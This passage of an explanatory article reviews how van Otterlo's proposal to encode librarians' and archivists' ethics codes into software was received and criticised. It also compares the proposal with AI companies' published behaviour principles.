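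The archivists' rule on putting researchers who are doing parallel work in touch, which van Otterlo quotes in both papers, offers another way to handle the case. Paul follows only part of it, since the lecturer learns that there is a rival but not who it is. Danielson finds the rule awkward in practice, because the archivist has to approach each researcher in confidence and one may be keener than the other. But the rule is close to an if-then rule, so it is easier to program than most of what the codes contain. A program built on it would have been a better test of van Otterlo's proposal, and might have introduced Ann to Carol instead of choosing between them.

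## Reception and later evidence

The gatekeeping paper seems never to have appeared in a journal. It was under review in 2017, but Tilburg University's record for van Otterlo lists no journal, and later authors cite the preprint. The closest thing to a formally published version is van Otterlo's 2017 chapter on "algivists".

### Who cites the paper

The paper appears to have drawn little response. Two later works from the library and archive field cite it, but neither takes up its idea of building a professional code of ethics into a program.

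The International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions (IFLA) quotes one sentence from the paper in an annex to its guidance on AI, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Freedom*. The sentence describes how algorithms could connect users to collections, personalise services and make better use of space. In the paper, it follows soon after the story of the robot archivist Paul, but IFLA uses it only to illustrate how many services AI might offer library users, then turns to privacy without mentioning codementalists. IFLA takes more from van Otterlo's practical work with sensors in library buildings. It cites his paper on the BLIIPS project when it advises libraries to run nudging experiments only on visitors who have been informed and have opted in.

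The other is a literature review of 50 journal articles, Sanbein's (2025) *Systematic review of archivists' evolving ethics in the age of artificial intelligence*. Sanbein credits van Otterlo with two positions. The first is a warning against opaque automated decisions about what to keep and who gets access, which is a fair summary of part of his paper. The second is support for "human-in-the-loop" designs, in which archivists keep authority over ethically sensitive decisions, but van Otterlo does not propose this. He wants people to train machines that gradually take over the main work of archives and libraries. He expects the machines to ask archivists for advice and allows that some may only ever be assistants, but he does not reserve any kind of decision for humans.

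In *Archives and AI*, Colavizza, Blanke and colleagues (2022) at the University of Amsterdam reviewed 53 works. Van Otterlo's paper is not among them, although he wrote it at the city's other university. This is partly because they started from a list of journals and conferences, where a preprint would not appear, and left the ethics of AI for future work. They also concluded that most of the discussion about the ethical implications of AI in archives had yet to take place, although van Otterlo had written some 40 pages on the subject four years earlier.

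Van Otterlo's starting point was also unusual. Gasparini and Kautonen (2022), in *Understanding Artificial Intelligence in Research Libraries*, classified 126 texts by the role they gave to librarians. The librarian was a professional who used AI tools in 43 texts, a guardian of values in 7, and somebody whom AI would replace in only 3. Another 38 gave librarians no role. Gasparini and Kautonen collected the texts in 2020, so the counts don't measure opinion since the spread of chatbots, but they suggest that few people in the field were looking for a way to make an AI replacement for librarians ethical.

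### Are the codes too general?

Andrew Cox, who studies the information professions at the University of Sheffield, argues in *The ethics of AI for information professionals* (2022) that professional codes are "too high level to offer precise or complete guidance" on AI. Cox does not cite van Otterlo and was not responding to him, but the objection applies to the central idea of van Otterlo's proposal.

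Van Otterlo takes some of his evidence from Pnina Shachaf's 2005 comparison of 28 national codes for librarians. Confidentiality and privacy appear in 24 of them, but free and equal access to information appears in only 17 and censorship in 16. These last two are the subjects a gatekeeping program most needs rules about. A builder who picked one of the other 11 codes would find nothing in it on equal access. The choice of code, which van Otterlo leaves open, could therefore matter more than anything the program learned afterwards.

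Library codes also tend to be short, and Cox thinks they increasingly give positive values as much weight as obligations. His example is the 2018 ethical framework of CILIP, the British library association. He finds such codes memorable and inspiring but not much immediate help with complicated cases. This trend is unhelpful for van Otterlo's purposes because prohibitions are easier to program than ideals.

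Cox's remedy is a set of eight scenarios for librarians and archivists to discuss. Each gives the reader a decision to make, with notes and questions but no correct answer. In one, a library has a new tool that recommends material based on past reading, and its users react in different ways. The tool might help them find things, but it might also make them afraid to read what they want. In another, a public forum needs automatic moderation that could block legitimate posts. In a third, a university library is asked to supply data for an app that nudges students towards better habits.

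Van Otterlo can reply to the criticism that codes are too general, since he never expected a code to be complete. In his design, the code sets the boundaries and machine learning "fills in the details left open by the code". For the forum, a program could start from a rule against censorship and learn from librarians' past decisions which posts they would remove.

This reply works less well for other scenarios. Some concern decisions made before any gatekeeping program runs, such as whether to accept a donation for AI tools that is tied to controversial material, which communities to consult about a project, or what to do when a partner's ethics look doubtful. An ethical program cannot settle whether the library should have acquired that program. A program also needs examples of good decisions to learn from, but Cox wrote his cases to start arguments. If experienced librarians disagree about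 the recommender, a program can learn the majority view or a compromise, but neither would come from the code of ethics.

The scenarios could still help answer van Otterlo's question of how to evaluate a codementalist's ethical performance. His only suggestion is to judge its "ability to participate in our culture", a phrase he borrows from the AI researcher Kenneth Forbus. Giving a program Cox's eight cases and having librarians criticise its reasons would be more informative.

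### What a program could learn from professionals

Experiments on sorting records give van Otterlo's reply some support. Colavizza and colleagues describe work by André Vellino and Inge Alberts (2016), who successfully trained programs on two collections of email to copy experts' judgments about which messages had business value. Deciding what to keep is one of an archivist's main gatekeeping tasks, so this is a case of software learning professional judgment from examples.

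Decisions about sensitive material look harder to automate. Michael Moss and Tim Gollins (2017) argue that a document's subject is not enough to determine whether it is sensitive, because sensitivity depends on the circumstances in which people produce and use the document. A program given only the text lacks that information, however many examples it is trained on. More modest uses may be realistic. Tim Hutchinson (2018) suggested using machine learning for triage, to pick out records that may raise privacy problems.

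Personal judgment adds another difficulty. In *Ethics and Deontology in Archival Practice*, which draws mainly on French practice, Casenave and Kane (2024) argue that archivists' decisions depend on subjective factors such as empathy as well as the rules of the profession. In their example, an archivist may be more willing to give a reader one record beyond the daily limit if the reader has travelled a long way. A program that observed the archivist might therefore record a request being granted one day and the same request being refused the next. Without information about the journey, it could not distinguish kindness from favouritism, a difference that matters under the principle of equal access.

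The most useful cases for training a program may also be the hardest to observe. Casenave and Kane report that archivists are sometimes pressured to authorise the destruction of historically important documents but rarely talk about it, perhaps because of their duty of discretion. The official record would show an authorised disposal, and a program trained on that record might learn to treat it as a good decision.

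Professionals can also act against their own code. Most national codes protect confidentiality, yet Kyle Jones and colleagues (2020), as Cox summarises them, found that academic libraries often used data on students' behaviour without consent, usually in projects meant to measure learning, and that many of the students did not know. A program that learned from these libraries' practice would give confidentiality very little weight. IFLA similarly notes that a program that generates subject headings may pick up the biases of the cataloguers who wrote the existing ones.

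Van Otterlo's design can resist this, but only if the builders treat confidentiality as a strict limit on conduct. If they treat it as one value among several and let the data adjust its weight, bad practice in the data will reduce that weight. Learning is therefore only a partial answer to Cox. It can supply details that the code leaves out, but someone still has to decide which parts of the code the data may not change.

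A Canadian dispute described by Casenave and Kane could not have been resolved well by adjusting weights. It concerned testimony that Indigenous people had given in connection with the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission. The government wanted to preserve the testimony as a memorial, while some of those who had testified wanted it destroyed to protect their privacy. In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled for destruction unless the people concerned chose otherwise, in which case their files could go to the national archives. A utilitarian program would have had to add up the interests of future readers and witnesses and apply the result to everybody, whereas the court left the choice to each person. A program could follow the court's rule, but one that only compares total benefits would have no basis for adopting it, because the rule is about who decides.

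### Guidance for staff and software in use

IFLA advises libraries to get informed consent for experiments, check how outside suppliers trained their systems, and review how those systems affect users' privacy. Like van Otterlo, it sees benefits in explainable systems, even if they perform somewhat worse. But it puts the duties on the staff who choose and run the software, and does not propose that the software follow a code of ethics.

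This division of labour depends on staff who are willing to question suppliers. Cox cites a 2015 study by Ferguson, Thornley and Gibb of libraries that put radio tags in their books, which suggests that librarians may rely too much on vendors to make technology ethical. The same weakness would affect van Otterlo's plan, because most libraries would probably buy a codementalist instead of building one, and would then need someone who could check whether the vendor had translated the code of ethics properly.

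The opt-in advice shows that guidance for staff can sometimes become a rule for a machine. "Do not experiment on a visitor who has not agreed" is more precise than most of what the professional codes contain, and specific enough to program without learned weights.

The Dutch National Archives now uses algorithms, though in a more limited role than Paul's. *Automatic text recognition "Loghi"* (2026), an entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, describes a program that turns scans of handwritten, typed and printed documents into searchable text. The program does not decide who may see a document, but it affects what people find, because a search will miss a name that the program has misread. The ethical question is mostly how accurate the program is, and whether it makes more errors on some kinds of records than on others. A code of ethics built into the program would do little to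 prevent those errors.

Eun Seo Jo and Timnit Gebru (2019), whose work Colavizza and colleagues include in their survey, also looked to archivists' principles, using archival standards of selection and description as a model for collecting AI training data that are less biased and better documented. Unlike van Otterlo's proposal to have the profession's values guide what a program does, this approach avoids having to translate ethics into logic, but it gives no direct control over the program's decisions.

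### Principles written by AI companies

The closest current parallels to the proposal are Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. These public documents describe in ordinary language how the companies want their general-purpose language models to behave, and the companies use them in training. In the method that Anthropic described in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles. A model then judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and these judgments supply the reward for further training. There is no sign that either company took the idea from van Otterlo.

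The two approaches still have much in common. In both, people write down the values first, outsiders can read and criticise them, and the system learns to handle situations that the text does not mention. The companies also avoid the step that van Otterlo left to later research, translating a vague text into logic, because a language model can work with a phrase such as "proper restrictions" without a programmer having to define it.

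But the model's interpretation of the phrase is then hidden in its numerical parameters. Van Otterlo wanted people to be able to inspect all of a machine's ethical bias at any time, and to be able to prove that the machine complies with the code. A reader can learn what the company intended from the constitution or the Model Spec, but has to test the model to find out what it does. Even after many successful tests, nobody can be sure how it will treat a request that hasn't been tried. Van Otterlo's small archive program is far easier to inspect, but nobody has shown that a program able to read letters and answer questions from the public could be as clear.

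The Model Spec also partly addresses conflicts, because it ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's own rules override those of a developer who builds on the model, and the developer's override the user's. This ranking would settle a dispute between a library and one of its readers over what the program should do, but it would not help the library weigh a dead author's privacy against a biographer's curiosity.

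The principles also differ in who writes them. Van Otterlo chose professional codes partly because he did not trust companies to regulate themselves. He lists promises that he says Google made and later broke, including one never to combine data from its different services. A company can revise its published principles when its interests change. Professional associations revise their codes too, but their members do not usually earn more by weakening a rule on readers' privacy. A library that uses a commercial model can include its own code in its instructions to the model, but under OpenAI's ranking that code would come second to the company's.
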